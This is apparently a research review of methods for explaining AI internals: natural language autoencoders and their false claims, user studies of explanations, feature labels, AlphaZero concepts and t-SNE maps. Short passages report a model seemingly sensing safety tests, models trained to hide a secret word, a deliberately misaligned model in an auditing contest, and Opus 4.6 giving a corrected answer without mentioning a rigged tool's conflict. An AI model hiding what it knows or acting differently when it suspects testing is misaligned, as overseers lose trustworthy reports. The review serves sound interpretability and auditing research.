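An explanation can score well on usefulness but badly on support because most of the questions are broad and most of the claims are specific. If an explanation gets the topic right and invents four details, 80 percent of its claims are unsupported, but it still gives the right answer to a question about the topic. One text in the study begins "Jonn Hart is a stage name" and gives his real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation for Qwen gave three different real names, all wrong, but a reader would still learn from it that the text was about somebody's real name.

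A false detail in an explanation can still be informative. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe explanations that name a particular king when the text mentions only his dynasty. The king's name still places the text in the right country and period.

Lek and colleagues also checked whether explanations convey more than a general theme. They paired each text with a very similar one that has a different answer to some question, as with "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They then compared the probability that the judge gave to the right answer with the text's own explanation and with its twin's:

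separation = ln (probability with its own explanation / probability with the twin's explanation)

In their own training runs, this score rose from between 0.6 and 1.1 after the initial training to between 1.2 and 2.4. An explanation that only mentions a loan of a book would score 0, so explanations carry some specific information. But most of the separation arose because the twin's explanation misled the judge. The right explanation raised the typical probability of a correct answer from 50 percent, with no explanation, to between 68 and 82 percent.

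Denamganaï used the reconstructor to test how well explanations matched activations. In all 320 comparisons, it matched the activation to its own explanation rather than to one from another conversation. When the alternative was the same explanation with one claim made false, the true version came closer to the activation only 60 percent of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, that result is hard to distinguish from guessing.

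Šekrst and Geld argue that this follows from the training. For reconstruction, an explanation only has to identify an activation, as a passport number identifies a person without describing them. The comparison is not exact, since most explanations get the theme roughly right, but the training loss does not require them to.

### Training on false summaries

In *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) trained natural language autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, varying only the initial summaries. For one version, they asked Claude to identify the most important features of each text and then write related nonsense in their place, with every statement false. For a text about a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century.

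| Initial summaries | Variance explained after initial training | Variance explained at the end | Plausible claims after initial training (%) | Plausible claims at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21 | 7.6 |
| False | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.7 |

Zhang and Turner call a claim "plausible" if it is true of the text. They avoid the word "true" because a claim that is false of the text might still be accurate about the model's computation. By the end of training, 99.3 percent of the claims from the version trained on false summaries were implausible, but its reconstructions were almost as good as the ordinary version's. A good reconstruction is therefore very weak evidence that an explanation is true.

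They suggest two ways this could happen. The explanations usually end with a paragraph about the last token of the text, and Claude tended to quote that token correctly even when told to lie. In a side experiment where the summaries contained only this last paragraph, the autoencoder still explained 0.67 of the variance. The false claims may also follow a pattern. If Claude tends to invent different things about cookery than about law, the reconstructor can infer the subject from what was invented.

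Training did remove material that didn't help reconstruction. When every summary ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", the verbalizer stopped writing it within 100 rounds. When Claude worked a love of Carthage into the summaries themselves, only 0.6 percent of explanations mentioned the city after 200 rounds. So irrelevant opinions in the summaries seem unlikely to survive training, but false statements can if they vary with the text.

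Zhang and Turner used one small model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's standard set-up. A larger model with more training might stop using the false style.

### A true explanation that earns no reward

Training can also fail to reward an explanation that is true and informative. Lek and colleagues show this with a model whose activations can only point right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) or down (0, −1), all equally likely.

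Suppose the activation is "right" and the explanation is "horizontal". This is true, and it rules out half of the possibilities. The reconstructor must output a list of length 1, and its best possible average loss is

2 − 2|μ|

where μ is the average of the activations that fit the explanation. Right and left average to (0, 0), so the loss is 2. The average of all four directions is also (0, 0), so the loss without any explanation is 2 as well, and the verbalizer earns nothing for writing "horizontal".

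"Right or up" also leaves two possibilities, but they average to (0.5, 0.5), which has a length of 0.71, and the loss falls to 0.59. The two explanations are equally informative, and the loss is lower for "right or up" only because its two activations are closer together.

Lek and colleagues propose a different reward in a method called Flow-NLA. The reconstructor receives the explanation and a copy of the activation with random noise added, and it has to remove the noise. The verbalizer's reward depends on how much its explanation helps with this, summed over many noise levels.

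In the example, noise has moved the activation from (1, 0) to about (0.55, 0.5). Without an explanation, "right" has a probability of 51 percent and "up" 44 percent, so the best estimate lies between them, at about (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. The explanation "horizontal" rules out "up", which raises the probability of "right" to 96 percent, moves the estimate to (0.91, 0), and reduces the error to less than 0.01. Over all noise levels, "horizontal" scores about ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which is the information gained by halving the number of possibilities.

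The researchers trained ordinary autoencoders and Flow-NLA on the same three models:

| Model explained | Method | Classification correct (%) | Claims unsupported or contradicted (%) | Writing defects per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 79.7 | 83.7 | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3 | 71.9 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Ordinary | 84.2 | 77.8 | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8 | 60.8 | 0.89 |
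| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Ordinary | 77.5 | 81.3 | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4 | 72.8 | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA's explanations were about as useful and contained clearly fewer unsupported claims, though most of their claims still lacked support. They were slightly worse for predicting whether Qwen and Apertus would answer or refuse a request, and slightly better for Gemma. Flow-NLA mainly kept explanations from getting worse after the initial training, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that its reward can still favour unsupported wording. The example with four directions explains why ordinary training ignores some true information, but not why the new reward should make false claims rarer, so the evidence for that result comes from the three experiments.

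### Do false claims become more common during training?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of false claims that stayed roughly flat during training. Lek and colleagues repeated the procedure on three open models and found that the rate rose. Zhang and Turner's ordinary autoencoder also got worse.

| Study | Models explained | Author of the initial summaries | Scoring of claims | Trend in false claims |
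|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | false claims about the text | roughly flat |
| Lek and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B, Apertus-v1.5-8B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | unsupported or contradicted | rising |
| Zhang and Turner | Qwen2.5-7B | Claude | 0 to 1, with partial credit | rising |

Part of the disagreement comes from what the studies measured. Lek and colleagues report correlations of 0.78 to 0.96 between reconstruction and a confabulation index, but the index averages unsupported claims with writing defects. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the writing got worse, so the part of the correlation that comes from writing defects is not in dispute. But unsupported claims also increased when Lek and colleagues counted them separately.

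Differences between the models may explain the rest. The open models in the two later studies are small, and among the four released autoencoders, the one for the smallest model produced the most unsupported claims. But the studies also used different judges and summaries, and none used the same judge to track Claude and the open models through training.

The studies' results are more consistent on the level of confabulation than on the trend. Lek and colleagues found support for 7.4 percent of claims from the released Qwen autoencoder, and Zhang and Turner measured 7.6 percent on one they trained themselves. In all three studies, ordinary training on reconstruction did not make false claims rarer. This is surprising, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a true claim usually harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one.

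### False of the text, true of the model

A claim that the text does not support may still be right about the model. In the language-switching case, nothing in the English messages supported the claim that the user spoke Russian, but the model acted as if it were true.

Researchers can create such cases on purpose by training a model to hint at a secret word without saying it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used four models, each with versions that hid the words "moon", "ship" and "snow". Verbalizers trained on the original models stated the secret word at 14 to 27 percent of positions. A judge who checked the explanations only against the text could count every mention as a confabulation. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues recovered the secret word for most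 models of this kind by describing how the altered model's activations differed from the original's.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) looked for information that a model encodes but does not report. They asked Qwen3-8B for the age group of a blog's author, the period when a book was written, and the native language of a person writing in English. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from explanations of a few of its own activations than from the text itself.

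The researchers also tried to reduce confabulation directly. For a short period at the end of training, a judge rewarded claims that were verifiably true of the text and penalised false ones. This made the explanations considerably more accurate. When the same reward was applied throughout training, the explanations became vague and full of hedges. Even the short version made the verbalizer worse at naming a concept that the researchers had artificially added to the activations. This may be because the concept is in the activations but not in the text, so a reward for agreeing with the text may train the verbalizer not to mention it.

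Claims about what a model believes are the hardest to check. In some safety tests, Opus 4.6 wrote nothing to suggest that it suspected a test, but explanations of its activations mentioned such a suspicion. These mentions became rarer when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, and more or less frequent when they pushed the activations toward or away from the idea of being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the explanations can detect a suspicion the model does not put into words. Šekrst and Geld object that an activation that only registered artificial-looking prompts would behave the same way. The experiments show that the explanations track some real difference between tests and ordinary use, but the word "suspicion" comes from the verbalizer.

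### Whose knowledge is in the explanation?

A verbalizer is a language model with its own knowledge. If the activation shows that a text is about the United States, the verbalizer can add that the currency is the dollar, whether or not the target model represented the dollar.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tests two older methods that answer questions about activations. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model without extra training, while LIT trains a model for the task. On six kinds of factual question used in earlier evaluations, LIT was right 64 percent of the time with Llama 3.1 8B, and Patchscopes 38 percent. The same model also scored 64 percent when given only the original text and the question. Good results on these questions are therefore not evidence that a method extracts anything from the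 activation beyond what is in the text.

For a stricter test, Li and colleagues taught the target model about invented people with invented countries, foods and sports. The target learned these facts, but neither method got any answers right. They then taught the facts to the verbalizer instead. A faithful verbalizer should have scored zero, because the target didn't know the facts, but the two methods scored between 12 and 50 percent. Each question had at most about ten possible answers, so the lower scores are close to guessing. But even a guess had to draw on names of invented foods and countries that the target had never seen.

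Natural language autoencoders, which Li and colleagues did not test, differ in that their verbalizers start as copies of the target model, so the two models have nearly the same knowledge. This makes errors from the verbalizer's extra knowledge less likely, but it also makes the source of a claim harder to identify. In the auditing contest, for example, the verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, which had been trained on documents about an invented Oxford study of the biases behind its habits. When an explanation mentioned this study, the information could have come from the activation or from the verbalizer's training. Either source is useful to an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned, but only its presence in the activation would show that the model was using the information at that moment.

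The secret-word experiments are better evidence that these verbalizers read the activation, because the verbalizer was not trained on the secret, and a claim about the moon in an unrelated conversation is unlikely to be a lucky guess.

### Rebuilding the text before answering questions

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) separates reading an activation from answering questions about it. In its method, AVPO, one model reconstructs the source text from an activation without being given any question. A second model, which is given neither the activation nor the original text, answers questions from the reconstruction. If an answer is wrong, a researcher can check whether the information was already missing from the reconstruction.

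After initial training on copying out the text, the first model writes eight reconstructions for each activation and learns to prefer the better ones. Their quality is

reward = 0.35 × gist + 0.35 × detail + 0.30 × match of names and numbers

where the first two parts measure how well the second model can answer a question about the main idea and a question about a detail. With activations from Llama 3.1 8B and a smaller Qwen model as the reader, this preference training raised the overall score from 0.39 to 0.62. The best of the earlier verbalizers in the comparison, which did not include natural language autoencoders, scored 0.49.

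The difference in confabulation was larger. On one-sentence summaries of patients' notes, three earlier verbalizers invented a patient's name in 87 to 99 percent of cases, compared with 10 percent for AVPO. But AVPO gave the correct name in only 3 percent of cases, so it mostly avoided errors by leaving names out. It identified the patient's sex 70 percent of the time, the same rate as a model given no information. With the Qwen reader, more than a third of its reconstructions were mostly repeated phrases.

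Like the text recovery methods of Morris and colleagues, AVPO produces text that a researcher can compare with the original word for word. But it is designed to recover only that original, so even a perfect reconstruction would omit a secret word or a planned rhyme that the original did not contain.

### How Anthropic reads the explanations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend paying attention to an explanation's themes rather than its individual details. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 check the claims that explanations of Opus 4.6's activations made about ordinary texts. Zhang and Turner report that in this test, 64 percent of claims about themes were true, compared with 28 percent of claims about particular people, places or things and 24 percent of claims about finer details.

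They also give more weight to claims that recur at several positions. To test this, they ran the verbalizer at the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim about the final token had appeared at the earlier ones. Recurring claims were more likely to be true. Deleting a claim and measuring how much worse the reconstruction gets is too noisy to judge a single claim, which is consistent with Denamganaï's 60 percent.

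The researchers look for confirmation from a method that does not involve the verbalizer. In one test, they rigged a calculation tool to return 492 instead of the correct 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer. The researchers confirmed this by tracing the computation through sparse autoencoder features, which showed that a feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model read the question. The explanations also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive.

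All the figures behind these rules concern claims about the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues extend the rules to claims about what a model thinks or plans, but nobody has measured how well they work there. Repetition may be less informative for such claims, because neighbouring activations share most of their context and a verbalizer that misreads one may misread the next in the same way. Relying on repetition can also lead a reader to dismiss something that the model represents at only a few positions. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, for example, explanations included the secret word far more often at the start of the model's reply than anywhere else.

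## Studies of people who use explanations

Researchers can check an explanation against its source text to see whether its claims are true, but to learn what readers will conclude from it, they have to give it to people and measure what they do next. After reading an explanation, people may follow a model's advice more often without being any better at predicting what the model will do.

### Trust and highlighted words

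The experiments on random highlighting that Sevastjanova and El-Assady cite come from *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018). Participants read hotel reviews and decided whether each was genuine or invented. Half of the reviews came from the travel site TripAdvisor, and paid workers made up the other half. A simple program that adds up a weight for each word could tell the two kinds apart 87 percent of the time.

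Lai and Tan recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person judged 20 reviews after three practice examples. Each version of the experiment had 80 participants, and nobody could take part in more than one.

| What participants saw with each review | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 51.1 |
| The program's prediction | 61.9 |
| The prediction and two similar reviews, one genuine and one invented | 69.7 |
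| The prediction and highlighted words | 72.5 |
| The prediction and a statement that the program is about 87 percent accurate | 74.6 |

The highlights marked the ten words in a review with the largest weights, but did not show whether a word counted toward "genuine" or "invented". When participants saw the highlights without the program's prediction, their accuracy improved only slightly. Lai and Tan suspect that this gain came from the practice examples. One of these was an invented review full of the word "my", and a participant later described looking for the same pattern.

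Lai and Tan measured trust as the share of reviews on which participants agreed with the program's prediction. That share was 78.7 percent with the highlights. When the researchers highlighted random words instead, it was 73.4 percent, still significantly higher than with the prediction alone.

The same figures suggest that the real highlights did little to help people notice the program's mistakes. Suppose participants had agreed with the program on a random 78.7 percent of reviews, regardless of whether it was right. They would have been correct whenever they accepted a right prediction or rejected a wrong one:

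0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13 = 0.712

Their actual accuracy was 72.5 percent, only about one point higher. It follows from the two percentages that they accepted about 79 percent of the right predictions and 74 percent of the wrong ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Accuracy rose mostly because the highlights persuaded people to follow a program that was usually right. The same persuasion would have lowered their accuracy if the program had usually been wrong.

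Figures for the program's accuracy had a similar effect. Participants who read that it was about 50 percent accurate, no better than chance, still followed it more often than those who read nothing about its accuracy. Adding that this meant 5 correct answers out of 10 lowered trust to a level not significantly different from that of participants who had seen no statement.

These results come from a program much simpler than a language model, and from a task at which unaided people do no better than chance. Readers with strong opinions about a text might be harder to persuade. But technical training may not be enough to keep people from being misled. In 2020, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues reported that data scientists misread the output of interpretability tools.

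### Predicting what a model will do

People can follow a model's advice without knowing anything about how it works. A better test of understanding is whether they can predict its behaviour in new cases. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) builds on this idea by defining a successful explanation as one that gives the reader a mental model that stays free of contradictions as they see more of the system's behaviour.

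They use the example of a self-driving car that hits a wall. Debris on its camera made it misread a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h, and a hidden bump then threw the speeding car off the road. Someone who hears only about the debris might conclude that speed alone caused the crash. That person would wrongly expect the car to crash on a smooth road too. Seeing it drive safely along one would reveal the gap in the explanation.

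Jacovi and colleagues warn that people often fill such gaps by imagining how a person would have acted. They cite an experiment by Upol Ehsan and colleagues in which both computer science students and people without technical training attributed human-like minds to AI systems. The effect was stronger when the explanation was in ordinary language. This is a particular concern for verbalizers because they produce sentences, which may describe a model as suspecting or planning something.

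Prediction tests can miss false beliefs that lead to correct predictions. A reader who wrongly thinks Claude adds 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 will still predict 95, and further correct sums will not contradict that belief. Jacovi and colleagues accept this consequence because they regard faithfulness as useful for a successful explanation but not strictly necessary.

People can also score well at predicting a model's answers because they know the subject. Suppose a model gets 90 out of 100 questions right. A reader who knows all the answers and always expects the model to be right will correctly predict 90 of its 100 answers, with or without an explanation. Researchers therefore need a comparison group that gets no explanation, and enough questions that the model gets wrong.

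Sevastjanova and El-Assady cite two experiments, a 2020 study by Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal and a 2021 study by Siddhant Arora and colleagues, as evidence that highlighting words does not help people predict a language model's output or edit a text to flip that output. Yet in a survey of more than 200 papers, highlighting and related methods were the most common kind of explanation, making up about 44 percent. Fewer than 1 percent of the papers used explanations that show what would have to change for the model to give a different answer, although psychological theory suggests that people prefer these.

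A reader who can predict a model's behavior well may not be able to explain it. In *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, Tan (2021) notes that most drivers can predict that a car will start when they turn the key but cannot explain why. Tan also cites psychological research from 1977 which found that people's accounts of their own reasoning can be highly inaccurate. Researchers who ask readers whether an explanation helped, or how they used it, should therefore treat the answers with caution.

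### Choosing texts that fit a feature label

A feature label is meant to describe the texts that activate a feature, so researchers can test whether it helps people recognise those texts. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested labels from five sources this way in *SAEExplainer*. Three annotators each judged 50 features. For each feature, they read a label without knowing its source, then chose between two texts with similar content, one that activated the feature strongly and one that did not activate it.

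| Source of the label | Average correct, out of 50 | Recognised, if the rest were guesses |
|---|---|---|
| SAEExplainer | 43.67 | 37 |
| Claude | 40.67 | 31 |
| GPT | 37.33 | 25 |
| Activation Oracles | 31.67 | 13 |
| Neuronpedia | 31.00 | 12 |

Guessing on all 50 features would give 25 correct answers. The last column is based on the assumption that annotators were always right when a label was informative and guessed otherwise. If the labels were informative for k features, annotators would score k + (50 − k)/2, so k is twice the score minus 50. On this assumption, SAEExplainer's labels were informative for about three times as many features as Neuronpedia's.

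The test covered only 50 features, so each score has a standard error of roughly 2 to 3.5 features. Chance could explain SAEExplainer's lead over Claude, but probably not its lead over Neuronpedia. He et al. report only averages for this test, so it is unclear how often the annotators agreed.

SAEExplainer is a language model that reads a feature's direction and writes a label for it. It is first trained on Neuronpedia's labels, then proposes six labels for each of several thousand other features. Another language model writes four texts to fit each label. The researchers run these texts through the model being explained and measure how strongly each text activates the feature. Further training makes SAEExplainer more likely to write labels whose texts activate the feature and less likely to write the others. Like SAGE, this method tests labels on new texts, but it also uses the results to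 train the model that writes the labels.

One feature in Llama 3.1 8B shows why this feedback matters. GPT-5 labelled it as third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in "-s", a category from school grammar, but text written to fit that label did not activate the feature. SAEExplainer's label described film titles containing the word "Hates". A text listing three such titles activated the feature about four times as strongly as the strongest example in Neuronpedia's records.

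A reader might easily have accepted GPT-5's label, because "hates" is a verb of that form. SAEExplainer's label may not be quite right either. The new text contained "Hates" three times, so this text doesn't show whether the feature responds to film titles or only to the word "Hates".

Rewarding strong activation can also make labels too narrow. When SAEExplainer chose among ten candidates instead of two, texts written from its labels activated the features more reliably, but the labels described less well how the features affected the model's output. He and colleagues suggest that the search selects for specific trigger words over a feature's broader meaning.

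The human test would not detect a label that fits only the strongest activations, such as "percentages" in the earlier example.

### Simple and elaborate labels for image models

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, tested labels over the whole range of activation, though for neurons in image models. They compared five labeling methods. Two, Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA, use language models to write the labels, and the other three choose a label from a fixed list of concepts.

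Raters saw a label and 15 images at a time, and marked the images that showed the concept in the label. The researchers then calculated the correlation between these marks and the neuron's activation. A perfect label would give a correlation of 1. They tested 1,000 pairs of neurons and labels, using 100 neurons from each of two models, with 90 images per pair and two raters per image.

Rater mistakes are a serious problem when a concept is rare. In a pilot study, about 13 percent of the marks were wrong. If 100 out of 10,000 images show a lizard, a rater with this error rate will correctly mark 87 of them and wrongly mark 1,287 others. Even when two raters both see a lizard in a random image, the probability that it is there is only

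0.87² × 0.01 / (0.87² × 0.01 + 0.13² × 0.99) = 0.31

Oikarinen and colleagues therefore used this formula to combine the marks instead of taking a simple majority. They also focused on images likely to be informative and corrected for this choice in the calculation. Together, these changes reduced the study's estimated cost from $108,000 to $720.

| Method | Uses a language model | Correlation, ResNet-50 | Correlation, ViT-B-16 |
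|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | no | 0.178 | 0.151 |
| CLIP-Dissect | no | 0.150 | 0.123 |
| INVERT | no | 0.126 | 0.077 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | yes | 0.158 | 0.067 |
| MAIA | yes | 0.122 | 0.094 |

The best method, Linear Explanations, assigned each neuron a single concept from its list. Oikarinen and colleagues give two reasons why the language models did not do better. The models labeled each neuron using only the images that activated it most, so their labels were often too specific to cover weaker activations. Their labels also varied more in quality, and were very accurate for some neurons but poor for others.

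Linear Explanations' lead is less secure than the study's averages suggest, because they include a second set of scores that combine human marks with estimates from SigLIP, a model that matches images to text. Linear Explanations also uses SigLIP to choose its labels, which may give it an advantage. In the table above, which leaves out the second set, Linear Explanations leads by only 0.02 to 0.03, with standard errors of between 0.01 and 0.02, and Describe-and-Dissect comes second on ResNet-50.

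The results may not carry over to language models. Oikarinen and colleagues expect labels written by language models to do better on sparse autoencoder features, because the strongest examples describe such features better than they describe neurons. The raters also judged only whether a concept was in an image and weren't asked to predict the neuron's activation, so the study measures how accurate the labels are, not how much people learn from them.

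Measures that are easier to collect are not a reliable substitute for tests with people. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on image models and adapted an automatic label score from language research. They validated the score in a user survey. Standard measures of an autoencoder's quality, such as how well it reconstructs its input and how much its features overlap, did not correlate with this score or with one another.

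### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The tests of labels used concepts that people already had. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, asked whether people could learn new concepts from AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself rather than from human games.

The journal paper *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025) describes a search for concepts in the form of directions in AlphaZero's activations. The method compares the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in a position with a worse line it had considered, and looks for a direction that separates the two. This can produce many directions of no interest, and the abstract compares the task to finding a needle in a haystack.

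Schut and colleagues therefore kept only novel concepts that another program could learn. To test whether a concept could be learned, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, then checked whether this student agreed with the full version more often in new positions. As a control, they trained the student on random positions instead. To test for novelty, they compared AlphaZero's games with human ones and kept concepts that were more typical of AlphaZero.

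Four top grandmasters then chose moves in positions that illustrated a concept, studied the moves AlphaZero preferred, and finally chose moves in positions they had not seen before. All four did better on the second set of positions than on the first.

This is the best evidence so far that people can learn from a machine's internal representations, but it is limited. If each player had been equally likely to get better or worse by chance, all four would have improved one time in 16. The control with random positions applied only to the program that served as a student. All the grandmasters studied AlphaZero's concepts, so their improvement could have come from practice with the task or a general feel for AlphaZero's style, rather than from learning particular concepts. The positions in the last phase may also have been easier.

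A comparison group of equally strong players who studied AlphaZero's moves in random positions would help to show whether the selected concepts contributed to the improvement. If this group improved just as much, the selected concepts would have added nothing.

Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that a weaker program had been able to learn, so their experiment doesn't show whether people could learn the concepts they discarded. It supports the claim that people can learn some machine concepts, but it doesn't test Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conjecture that people can learn nearly all the important ones.

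*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports that human concepts fade in the deeper layers of a chess network that plays at grandmaster level. The researchers could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy in the early layers, but with only 50 to 65 percent in deeper ones. They describe the deeper representations as alien. But as in the Othello experiments, the deeper layers may encode human concepts in a form that the researchers did not test.

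### How far chess resembles language

Chess is unusually well suited to a teaching experiment. Every game has a result, and AlphaZero plays better than any person, so a grandmaster who disagrees with its move has good reason to reconsider. Grandmasters have also spent years learning to recognise patterns on the board. A reader who disagrees with a language model about what a sentence means has much less reason to reconsider, and there may be no result to show which interpretation is right.

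Tan distinguishes between emulation and discovery tasks. In emulation tasks, models learn to reproduce human judgements, such as whether one sentence follows from another. In discovery tasks, the right answer doesn't come from human judgement, so a model can find patterns that people miss. Most language tasks that researchers study are emulation tasks, whereas chess is closer to discovery.

Some language tasks also have clear outcomes. Movva and colleagues could check their labels on new headlines because readers either click on a headline or don't. Predictions of the next token can also be checked against the actual text. In the experiment by Shlegeris and colleagues, even people who practised this task for hours remained far behind GPT-3. But they saw only the right answers, not examples selected to illustrate a particular pattern the model uses, like those Schut and colleagues gave the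 grandmasters.

A similar experiment would be possible with sparse autoencoder features. A computer can check whether a text activates a feature, even if nobody can say what the feature means. Researchers could test people on new texts before and after showing them examples of one feature, and give a comparison group examples of an unrelated feature. The intruder test by Paulo and Belrose comes fairly close, since it used examples without labels. But they took the test themselves, and it measured whether they could see a pattern at once, not whether they could learn one.

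### Which paths of the decision tree have evidence?

None of these experiments follows a reader along a whole path of the rationalization tree. That would require recording what people believe about a model before and after they see an explanation.

The random highlights come closest to a case of readers believing an unfaithful explanation. They made people follow the program more often, but Lai and Tan did not ask participants what they thought the program was doing. Some may have formed a false theory about the highlighted words, while others may have just found the program more impressive.

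The real highlights fit the path for incomplete explanations, because they showed which words mattered but not in which direction. The grandmasters are the nearest example of people changing their mental model to fit a faithful explanation, although they received a set of moves to study, not an explanation of how AlphaZero chose them.

There is less evidence about readers who resist explanations. Some people who rejected the program's predictions when shown the real highlights may have distrusted a faithful explanation, and some who rejected them when shown random highlights may have noticed that the highlights made no sense. The experiment recorded both as disagreement with the program. Sevastjanova and El-Assady planned user studies to measure rationalization, and those studies would need to distinguish between these two reasons for disagreeing.

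Like the tree, the experiments also leave out the case in which a false explanation agrees with what the reader already believes. Claude's account of how it adds numbers would make a good test. One group of readers could see the school method that Claude describes, and another could see the two paths that Anthropic traced. Both groups could then predict what happens when researchers disable the path for the last digit. Readers who believed that Claude uses the school method would have no reason to expect the answer to stay roughly the right size.

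## Design of tools for interpreting embeddings

Analysts often start with a two-dimensional map that should place words or texts with similar embeddings close together. *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?* (2023), a review of visual tools for machine learning, found that 31 percent of the papers it covered used t-SNE or a similar mapping method. Such a map is easy to read, but it can show groups that barely exist in the model and hide real ones.

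### Four points on a page

Suppose four words have embeddings that are all 1 unit apart. In three dimensions they form a pyramid with four triangular faces, but no arrangement on a flat page keeps all six distances equal. If the points form a square with sides of 1, the diagonals are 1.41. If three of them form a triangle with sides of 1 and the fourth sits in the middle, the fourth is 0.58 from each of the others.

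A flat map of four embeddings that are all the same distance apart must make some pairs look closer than others. Among any four points on a page, some three form an angle of at least 90 degrees, and the side opposite that angle is at least 1.41 times as long as the shorter of the other two. Arranging the points in a square keeps the ratio of the longest distance to the shortest at this minimum. Embeddings with 4,096 numbers have room for 4,097 points at equal distances, so a map of them can be far more misleading than a map of four.

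### What t-SNE and UMAP preserve

The two most popular methods, t-SNE and UMAP, give up on distances and try to keep neighbours together. For each point i, t-SNE converts distances into shares that add up to 1:

share of j = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) / (sum of exp(−d_ik² / 2σ_i²) over all other points k)

Here d_ij is the distance between points i and j in the original embeddings, and σ_i sets the size of i's neighbourhood. The analyst chooses roughly how many neighbours each point should have, a setting called perplexity, and the program adjusts σ_i to match. It then moves the dots until their shares, calculated with a slightly different formula, are as close as possible to the original shares. UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours and arranges the dots so that linked points are close together.

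Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) point out in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that adding the same amount C to every squared distance leaves the shares, and therefore the map, unchanged. The addition multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction in the formula for the shares by exp(−C/2σ_i²), which cancels.

A t-SNE map can hide the fact that words are almost equidistant, as the four number words from the toy example show. The squared distance is 1 between the two percentages and between the two sums of money, and 16 or 17 between a percentage and a sum of money. Giving each word an extra coordinate of its own, set to 22.4 for that word and 0 for the other three, adds about 1,000 to every squared distance. The closest words are then 31.7 units apart and the furthest 31.9, but t-SNE can still draw exactly the same map as before, with two clearly separate pairs.

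In the example, the silhouette score, a common measure of how distinct groups are, falls from 0.75 to less than 0.01. For each point, the score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, where a is the average distance to the point's own group and b is the average distance to the nearest other group. Bergam and colleagues prove that for any clustered dataset, there is another with the same t-SNE maps whose groups are arbitrarily indistinct.

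Ignoring a constant can also be useful, because random noise spread over thousands of dimensions adds about the same amount to every squared distance. t-SNE may therefore reveal real groups that the noise obscures. The words in the example keep the same nearest neighbours, so the map correctly shows which words are closest, but not how much closer they are.

When points are almost equidistant, tiny changes to the data can rearrange the map. Bergam and colleagues took 200 equidistant points, changed the squared distances by no more than about 1 percent, and got very different maps from t-SNE. UMAP was just as unstable on the same data. In another experiment, t-SNE clearly separated 400 points into two groups, but the groups disappeared when the researchers added a single point at the centre of the data. The new point was the nearest neighbour of most of the others, so it pulled them together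 on the map.

An older method, principal component analysis (PCA), tends to produce the opposite error. It finds the plane along which the points spread out most and discards everything else. If PCA reduced the toy example to a single coordinate, it would keep the one that separates numbers from verbs. "At a rate of 9.6" and "a fine of $9.6" would then land on the same spot, hiding the split between percentages and money.

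### How analysts use the maps

In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed 136 visual analytics papers that used low-dimensional maps. t-SNE was used in 75 papers and UMAP in 31, and 44 percent of the 136 gave no reason for their choice of method. Based on earlier experiments, the researchers judged that t-SNE and UMAP suit tasks such as finding a point's neighbours or identifying clusters, while PCA and related methods are better for comparing distances, cluster densities, or how far apart labelled classes are. Many of the papers used t-SNE and UMAP for these comparisons anyway.

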